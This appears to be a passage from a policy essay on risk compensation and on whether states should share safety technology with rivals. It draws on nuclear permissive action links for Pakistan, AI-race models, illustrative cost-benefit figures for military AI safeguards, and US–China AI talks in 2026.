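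The labs would have gone faster if they could. With a quarter of their computing power reserved for safety, they could put at most 75% into capability research, and they used all of it. This resembles the capped version of the single-operator model. It also fits the enmity result, because the labs were already racing hard before the safety effort increased. Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can lower the risk without slowing the race.

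### How people behaved in an experimental AI race

In all these models, decision makers weigh the danger accurately and respond to it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played the head of a technology company racing against one other person.

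In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

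| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of unsafe choices | Resulting average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 6% |
| 60% | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | 56% | 51% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. People did choose unsafe development more often when the maximum was 10%, which is consistent with risk compensation, but the effect was small. If a safeguard had cut the maximum from 90% to 10% and people had changed their behaviour as much as these groups differed, that change would have offset only about 2% of the safeguard's benefit.

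Even that small difference is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how the others behaved, and about 70% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once they adjusted for members' characteristics, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant from the second round onwards.

The opponent's behaviour mattered more. The odds of a player choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this result was weaker than the study's title suggests and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance, and an association between one round and the next does not prove that one player's choice caused the other's. Participants' willingness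 to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict who would play unsafely.

If governments behaved like these players, one given a safeguard would take only slightly more risk, but any extra risk it took could lead its rival to take more too. The experiment cannot show how far that would go in a race between states, because a setback cost the players a few pounds at most and hurt nobody else, whereas a government that deploys a dangerous weapon may endanger its own population and its enemy's.

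## Have governments withheld safety technology for fear of emboldening its user?

The best-documented case is from 2001, when the United States considered how to help Pakistan secure its nuclear arsenal. Some American experts argued that giving Pakistan the best locks would encourage it to keep its weapons ready for use. By most accounts the government withheld the locks, but the officials who explained the decision gave other reasons.

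A permissive action link is essentially a coded switch in a weapon's firing circuit. Most of these switches disable themselves after several wrong codes, and some set off a small explosion that ruins the warhead (Sanger and Broad, 2007, *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, New York Times).

The United States wanted its main enemy to have such controls. *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age*, by four American officers (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996), traces the policy to President Kennedy, whose fear of "war by accident" led him to offer other nuclear states technical and procedural help. According to RAND, the United States shared the technology itself with the Soviet Union. Officials told Sanger and Broad that Washington had in the past shared ideas about such safeguards, but not the technologies.

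A lock makes unauthorised use less likely on any day when a weapon is assembled and in the field, but it may also increase the number of such days. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country without locks deploys its weapons only in crises, for 10 days a year, and that locks would prevent nine in ten unauthorised launches. If the country still deploys for 10 days a year, locks cut the annual risk by 90%. If locks lead it to deploy for 100 days, the risk is the same as it was without them, and if it deploys all year, the risk is 3.65 times as high.

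This treats every day as equally dangerous. Days in a crisis are probably more dangerous, and most of the added days of deployment would be quiet, which strengthens the case for the lock. But a lock cannot stop a leader who has the codes from ordering a launch because of a false alarm, and every extra day of deployment adds to that risk.

### The argument for withholding the locks

In *A New Equation*, a collection of four essays on American policy towards India and Pakistan (Feinstein, Clad and colleagues, 2002), Lee Feinstein opposed giving the two countries permissive action links. He had served on the State Department team that responded to their 1998 nuclear tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2002), the think tank that published the essays. He accepted that the links would make Indian and Pakistani weapons safer and more secure, but objected that they would also make it easier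 for either country to deploy its weapons regularly.

David Albright, the president of the Institute for Science and International Security, wanted all American help to be based on the assumption that Pakistan would keep storing its weapons in pieces. He ruled out permissive action links, coded launch controls and sensors that keep a weapon from detonating outside its intended flight conditions. He approved of stronger vaults, surveillance equipment, better accounting for nuclear material and programmes to vet staff. This distinction makes sense as a precaution against risk compensation. A better vault gives a government no reason to take a weapon out, because the vault protects the weapon only while it is stored there, whereas a lock built into the warhead protects it anywhere.

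Albright's evidence that a government would respond in this way was an anecdote. Bruce Blair, who headed the Center for Defense Information, told him that, according to a senior Russian official, Indian nuclear officials had asked for help making permissive action links. The Indians reportedly said the locks would let them keep weapons at higher readiness while assuring their political leaders that the weapons were safe. This is the closest any account comes to a prospective user announcing its own risk compensation. But the story passed through two people before it reached Albright, it concerns India rather than Pakistan, and it describes only what officials hoped to do.

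Lewis Dunn, another contributor, agreed that almost any help would raise each country's "nuclear comfort level" and could make it readier to expand its arsenal or deploy weapons in a crisis. But he thought worries about losing control of the weapons would not stop leaders who believed their country's security demanded deployment. Withholding locks might therefore encourage restraint in quiet times but leave the weapons without locks in a crisis, when they would matter most. Feinstein described how, in such a crisis, soldiers would be joining warheads to missiles and moving them over very poor roads. If one exploded by accident, Pakistan might take it for an Indian attack, while India might take it for a sign that Pakistan was about to strike.

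### The reasons officials gave

RAND attributes the fear of higher readiness to American policymakers. Feinstein and Albright wrote from outside government, which Feinstein had only recently left. The officials who spoke to Sanger and Broad described two debates about sharing security techniques with Pakistan, one after the 1998 tests and one after the attacks of September 2001. Weapons scientists favoured sharing, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere said it would be illegal. Some feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American warheads. The Pakistanis suspected that an American device might contain a secret "kill switch". In 1998 the Clinton administration also still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its weapons. Nobody in the article objects to sharing on the grounds that it would make Pakistan bolder.

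Other sources from the period are consistent with this. The Arms Control Association (2001) quoted a Bush administration official who cited the Atomic Energy Act and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. When Frketic and colleagues summarised the likely objections to helping new nuclear states, they listed the encouragement of proliferation, legal obstacles and the loss of secrets, but not riskier handling of the weapons.

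The legal objection can rest partly on the fear of emboldenment, however. The treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states, a category that includes Pakistan and India, to make nuclear weapons. Dunn asked whether helping those two governments with security would count as encouragement, since it would ease their worries about losing control and might lead them to build more weapons. A lawyer who answered yes for that reason would be predicting risk compensation.

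The law was also easier to get around than officials implied. In the 1970s, French scientists described their warhead ideas to American counterparts, who told them in general terms whether they were on the right track. Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, cites this as proof that a determined administration could evade the law. If so, the Bush administration probably had other reasons for obeying it, but concern about Pakistan's readiness need not have been one of them. Lewis points out that the French method would have required Pakistan to reveal details of its designs, which its leaders were presumably unwilling to do.

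The motives are easier to separate in China's case, because the treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state. The Clinton administration refused to share the locks with China in the early 1990s. According to Sanger and Broad, experts inside the administration feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American systems worked. Neither fear was about how China would behave once its weapons were safer.

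RAND also blames a lack of earlier contact between experts for the failures to share safety technology with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances favoured sharing. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding also emphasises technical cooperation in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), his study of when states transfer nuclear safety technology. On this explanation, Pakistan might have gone without American locks even if nobody had worried about its readiness.

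### When to help a new nuclear state

Feaver and Niou (1996) had already modelled the wider choice in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*. They began with the dilemma that denying countries access to critical materials discourages them from building nuclear weapons, but makes those that go ahead anyway more likely to end up with unsafe arsenals. Once a country has gone ahead, the United States can attack it, keep pressing it to disarm, or accept its new status and help make its weapons safe.

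In their models, the right option depends partly on whether American preferences about proliferation are "purist" or "pragmatist". It also depends on the new nuclear state's size, its affinity with the United States, its tolerance for risk, and how far its weapons program has got. The state may have no weapon yet, have weapons but not have deployed them, be deploying them, or have finished.

That last factor matters most for risk compensation. A state that keeps its warheads in pieces can still decide to assemble and deploy them, and a lock makes that step less dangerous. A state that already keeps its whole arsenal on alert has little room to take more risk in response, so a lock would mainly make it safer. The race in *Safety Not Guaranteed* followed the same pattern.

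Feaver and Niou treated North Korea as a special case, a small enemy of the United States in a game where each side tries to influence the other's expectations. North Korea would most like the United States never to attack, and the United States would most like North Korea never to deploy. An early offer of locks could undermine the American position by suggesting that Washington had already resigned itself to deployment. The offer might then lead to deployment even if the locks themselves made nobody feel safer.

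### Pakistan's readiness without American locks

Pakistan's peacetime storage of its nuclear weapons after 2001 was roughly what Feinstein and Albright had wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2009) put the arsenal at about 60 warheads. Pakistan reportedly stored them unassembled, keeping the nuclear cores separate from the explosives and both away from the missiles and aircraft. Lewis gave a similar description a year later.

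This does not show that withholding the locks kept readiness low. Albright himself had suggested that Pakistan stored its weapons in pieces because their design was not safe enough to store them whole. Pakistan had also developed its own controls, including a system of codes that its officials had described since the early 2000s as the "functional equivalent" of permissive action links. Lewis thought these devices probably armed the weapon from the cockpit or the missile launcher, which would make them easier to bypass than a lock built into the warhead. Pakistan therefore had some of the control that was expected to embolden it, but as far as outsiders could tell in 2010, it still normally kept its weapons in pieces. This is modest evidence against that fear, though a better lock might have had a larger effect.

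The United States may not have withheld its help. The Columbia Journalism Review pointed to a November 2007 MSNBC report that in 2003 the United States had secretly given Pakistani scientists technology and training to develop permissive action links. The Review judged the New York Times account, published less than two weeks after MSNBC's, too vague to rule out such sharing. If MSNBC was right, Pakistan received the help and did not visibly raise its peacetime readiness in the following years.

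The absence of American locks seems to have restrained Pakistan very little in a crisis. During the Kargil fighting with India in 1999, the Clinton administration pressed Pakistan's prime minister to back down because it feared that Pakistan was preparing its arsenal for use. Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear security, later said that however far apart the components were, the weapons would be "ready to go in no time". *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Khan, 2019), by the retired Pakistani brigadier Feroz Khan, describes military doctrines that call for sudden moves from peace to crisis to war. These accounts support Dunn's view that leaders who think they need their weapons will deploy them with or without good locks.

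The arsenal has also grown. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) estimates it at about 170 warheads. Satellite images show what appear to be newer launchers, although there is little authoritative information about the units that operate them. Nobody can observe how Pakistan would have behaved with American locks. The 2002 essays are good evidence that informed people feared risk compensation, but that fear is not evidence that it would have happened.

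Lewis described a different way American help could raise Pakistan's readiness. If Pakistani officials believed that talks with the Americans had revealed where the weapons were, they might put the weapons on alert early in a crisis, before the United States could seize them or India could destroy them. They might also keep a few weapons assembled and leave them out of the official count. If readiness rose for these reasons after a transfer of safety technology, an observer could easily mistake distrust of the supplier for emboldenment.

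### Night vision, flight software and satellite warnings

While Washington debated the locks, it gave Pakistan other equipment with much more obvious uses in battle. Sanger and Broad report that a secret programme worth almost $100 million included helicopters and night-vision goggles for guarding nuclear sites. Night-vision equipment had led the US Army itself to take on flights it had previously avoided. Pakistan was often reluctant to show American officials where or how it used the gear, so they could not be sure that it stayed with the guards. The United States evidently accepted some risk of strengthening Pakistan's forces when it thought the security gain was worth it and the law allowed the transfer.

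Export rules for aircraft are based more on what a technology can do than on how it might change its user's behaviour, and they do not exempt safety functions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, defines active flight control systems as those that automatically prevent unwanted motions or structural loads. That definition could cover much of flight envelope protection, and the arrangement's control list includes some of the technology and source code for developing active flight control systems. The United States also controls software written for its fighters under its rules on military aircraft. Officials could therefore withhold collision-avoidance software from a rival without considering whether it would lead the rival's pilots to fly lower.

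Foreign air forces receive Auto GCAS. Lockheed Martin includes it in the F-35 and in the newest F-16s, which it has sold to countries such as Slovakia and Bahrain, and Israel is due to add it to its existing F-16s. No government is known to have refused to export it for fear of emboldening pilots. But the United States wants these partners to fight well, so it would have little reason to object if their pilots became somewhat bolder. It does not sell fighters to Russia or China, so it has little occasion to consider sending them the software alone.

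The United States does warn China and Russia of possible satellite collisions. After an American communications satellite and a defunct Russian one destroyed each other in 2009, the US military expanded its tracking service to warn operators around the world, including Chinese and Russian ones, when an object was likely to pass dangerously close. A warning can save a satellite that helps a rival's forces communicate or find targets. But a collision scatters debris that threatens American satellites too, and the warning need not reveal how the sensors work. Warnings also give the recipient little reason to take more risks, because flying a satellite close to debris brings no military advantage.

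## When is it worth making a rival's military AI safer?

Most AI safeguards are harder to judge than a satellite warning. A state that gives a rival a safeguard gains if accidents that would harm both sides become less likely. It loses if the safeguard helps the rival's forces fight better, or leads the rival to rely on its AI so much more that some of the danger returns.

The giver's balance for one year is:

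H × n₀ × (p₀ − p₁) − H × p₁ × (n₁ − n₀) − F

Here n is how heavily the rival uses the system, p is the chance that each use leads to an accident that harms the giver, and H is how much harm that accident would do to the giver. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the rival gets the safeguard. H × n₀ × (p₀ − p₁) is the fall in shared risk if use stays the same, H × p₁ × (n₁ − n₀) is the added risk from heavier use, and F is the harm to the giver from the rival's added fighting strength.

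If F is zero, a safeguard that prevents four in five accidents is worth sharing as long as the rival's use of its military AI grows less than fivefold. If F is large, sharing can be a mistake even if use does not grow.

### A false-alarm check and a drone monitor

The figures in these two cases are invented. In one, the rival uses AI to watch for missile attacks. Each year there is a 2% chance of a false alarm serious enough to reach the rival's leaders, who would launch missiles after one such alarm in 20. The chance of a mistaken launch is therefore 0.1% a year. If a launch would cost the giver $100 trillion, the giver's expected loss is $100 billion a year.

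The giver offers software that checks each alarm against an independent set of sensors and removes four false alarms in five. If the rival's leaders stayed as cautious as before, the expected loss would fall to $20 billion. But they trust the improved system more and would launch after one false alarm in ten, so the expected loss is $40 billion. The rival also becomes harder to surprise, which costs the giver $5 billion a year.

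In the other case, the rival's attack drones make 10,000 flights a year and crash on 2% of them. One crash in 100 also damages one of the giver's ships or aircraft, at a cost of $10 million, so the giver expects to lose $20 million a year. A monitor that takes over just before a collision prevents four crashes in five, which would cut the loss to $4 million. The rival then doubles its flights, and the loss rises to $8 million. The rival still has 120 fewer crashes a year than before, but the giver has to spend another $200 million on air defence.

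| Yearly effect on the giver | False-alarm check | Drone monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in shared risk if use stays the same | +$80 billion | +$16 million |
| New danger from wider use | −$20 billion | −$4 million |
| Rival's added fighting strength | −$5 billion | −$200 million |
| Balance | +$55 billion | −$188 million |

The answers differ because a mistaken launch would be a disaster for the side giving the safeguards, while nearly all the drone crashes harm only the rival. Risk compensation does not explain the difference, since the offset is 25% in both cases.

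### What would reverse each answer

Sharing the false-alarm check becomes a mistake if the rival's leaders come to trust it too much. If they would launch after half of the remaining false alarms, the expected loss would be $200 billion, twice what it was without the check. Sharing breaks even if they would launch after just under 24% of the remaining false alarms.

The rival's engineers could also cancel the safety gain. Making any warning system more sensitive reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, and a government that mainly fears missing an attack could make the improved system more sensitive until false alarms were as common as before. The country that supplied the safeguards would then face a stronger rival and be no safer, even if the rival's leaders stayed cautious.

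The answer also depends on how dangerous the warning system was before it was made safer. If the expected loss was less than about $8 billion, rather than the $100 billion assumed here, the reduction in shared risk would be worth less than the $5 billion cost of a stronger rival. Nobody knows the expected loss for any real warning system.

The drone monitor becomes worth sharing if a crash could start a fight. Suppose the drones patrol a disputed border, and one crash in 10,000 leads to a clash that costs the giver $50 billion. The original 200 crashes a year then carry an added expected loss of $1 billion, and the 80 that remain with the monitor carry $400 million. This $600 million reduction raises the balance from −$188 million to +$412 million. Sharing would break even if one crash in 32,000 led to a clash, a chance too small for any government to measure. Sharing would also bring a small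 net gain if the drones faced only a third country that the giver had no interest in defending, because F would then be close to zero.

### The positions on sharing

People who favour sharing safeguards argue that a rival's accidents endanger everyone, because a faulty military system could start a war whichever country built it. RAND wrote in January 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute, then a new government body, wanted its best practices "globally adopted to the greatest extent possible".

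Opponents reply that making weapons more reliable makes them more effective, and that safety research can also help a rival unintentionally. RAND gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. In a few cases, discoveries in this field have inspired AI designs that are more efficient but no safer. These designs suit developers with limited computing power, including Chinese developers whom American export controls cut off from the best chips.

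The argument for sharing applies to the false-alarm check and the argument against it applies to the drone monitor, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. They do disagree about systems like the border drones, which are useful weapons but might also start a war by accident.

The non-technical subjects that RAND preferred include how to run a safety institute and the "red lines" beyond which an AI system's abilities become a serious concern. The United States might also learn from the exchange, since all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting. But non-technical exchange protects secrets better than it prevents wider use, which RAND admitted some of these subjects could still encourage. For example, developers can learn from an agreed red line how far they can go before anyone objects, and a respected risk procedure may give a general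 grounds to approve a system he would otherwise have held back.

### If the rival would build the safeguard anyway

If the rival would develop a safeguard anyway, sharing it only means the rival gets it sooner. If developing it would take the rival six months, the giver should count only six months of net benefit or harm. Sharing the false-alarm check would then be worth $27.5 billion, and sharing the drone monitor would cost $94 million. The shorter period reduces both figures, but it does not make sharing a safeguard worthwhile if it wasn't already.

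RAND's reply that even a few months could matter applies to both cases, because the rival may soon use its drone force against the country that gave it the safeguard, and its warning system may raise a false alarm next week. If AI progress sped up, each month without a good safeguard might also be more dangerous, because the rival would field new systems faster.

Some effects outlast the six months. The rival keeps anything it learns that it can use in other weapons, and an accidental war cannot be undone. A rival may also be able to build a safeguard long before it chooses to. If its armed forces give safety a low priority, sharing the safeguard could put it into use years earlier, provided that they install it.

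### Which kinds of safety research carry the least risk

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, compares areas of research on four risks of cooperating. Cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival more than its partner, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

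| Area | Example | A main risk | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | A partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Common standards for reporting incidents | A country steers the standards to suit itself | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner misuses it or tampers with it | More challenging |
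| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can attack computer networks | The tests reveal secrets, or show how to get more out of a model | More challenging |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it mostly involves confirming existing claims. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, countries let one another fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols are also suitable because they mostly contain common knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues did not conclude that rivals should avoid the other two areas. Some evaluations, such as tests for biased or false output, need not reveal any secrets.

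The ranking covers AI safety research in general, not weapons, and it leaves out the benefits of cooperation. It can therefore show which areas are less dangerous to share, but not whether they are worth sharing. Bucknall and colleagues mention that safety advances could make a system more suitable for deployment, but they do not assess this for each area, and the ranking gives little weight to wider use. They see less risk in jointly evaluating the systems that monitor and control an AI than in jointly evaluating the AI itself. For military AI, evaluating the monitoring and control systems may be the riskier of the two, because a dependable monitor allowed the US Air Force to let unproven software fly the X-62A.

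### Ways to limit the effect

A state could give its rival only safeguards that restrict what the rival's forces do. For example, software that keeps the rival's drones out of the state's airspace reduces the risk to both sides without making the drones better at flying low. But the rival can alter such safeguards. Its engineers can change the coordinates that define the boundary, lower the minimum height in a collision monitor, or delete a step that requires human approval and keep the rest of the program.

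The giver could try to stop the rival from altering a safeguard by supplying it on a sealed computer that runs only approved software. But the rival could not check whether the computer could also disable its weapons, as Pakistan feared American nuclear locks could. If the giver hands over the source code instead, the rival can inspect it but can also change it. A rival is therefore unlikely to install a safeguard that it cannot alter.

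Even if a rival leaves a restriction unaltered, its commanders may release weapons that they would have held back without the restriction. The rival may also see no reason to accept a restriction that brings it no military benefit.

The giver could instead make its help conditional on agreed limits. It might supply the drone monitor in return for a promise to keep armed drones 50 kilometres from the border. Radar could check that promise, but not a promise that a person will approve each strike. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why nuclear treaties were easier to verify. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no equivalent test, and methods for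 examining the inside of a neural network are not yet good enough to settle a dispute between experts. A force could also pass an inspection and load different software afterwards.

If the rival breaks its promise, the giver can't take the safeguard back. The giver could withhold updates, but this would give the rival another reason not to depend on the safeguard. Limits can also expire while the rival keeps the technology. New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, ended in February 2026.

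Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI, partly because the technology could change during negotiations. They suggest that governments can meanwhile use confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. Joint research on verification would also help. Bucknall and colleagues rank it among the less risky areas for cooperation, and it would give conditional deals the verification they lack. But they call the existing methods for proving that an AI system meets its specification inadequate for language models and complex autonomous agents.

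A third approach is to help only with systems whose failure would harm both sides, such as missile warning. This fits the balance best, but secrecy makes it difficult. To get help that suits its own sensors, the rival would have to reveal how its warning system works and what it cannot detect, which is the information an attacker would most want. The rival could also use the help for other purposes. Software that rejects false missile alarms by comparing two sensors, for example, might help a weapon reject false targets.

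Secrecy is less of an obstacle to sharing a safeguard when the idea behind it is simple. Bucknall and colleagues note that early permissive action links were simple enough for American experts to explain without giving away weapon secrets. A rival that builds its own version from a description also need not fear a foreign backdoor, but the giver has no control over the result. A cautious giver would therefore share a safeguard only if the benefits would still outweigh the risks after the rival had removed every restriction.

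### US–China talks in late 2026

Washington and Beijing have concentrated on exchanging information and agreeing on principles. None of the measures they have announced would transfer a safeguard for a weapon.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At their presidents' summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

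Defence officials from the two countries discussed those communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Neither Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) nor the American account, Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions AI. The AI dialogue seems to be separate from the military one, although an accident involving military AI would concern both.

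In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their AI dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). The risk depends on exactly what they share. Sharing a general testing procedure is close to what Bucknall and colleagues call a protocol, while sharing the tests themselves could show a rival how to get dangerous performance from a model. Better testing could also help a general staff identify which models are reliable enough to use.

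The US and China are still competing while they hold talks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in the week of the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

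The most direct statement about military AI came after that meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI. He also said, more narrowly, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The broad version would require a person to take part in every drone strike, while the narrow one might let a person approve the start of a campaign and leave the individual strikes to AI.

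*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. In November 2024, the two countries' leaders made a more specific agreement to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The new understanding could cover far more weapons, but neither side can check whether the other is following it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
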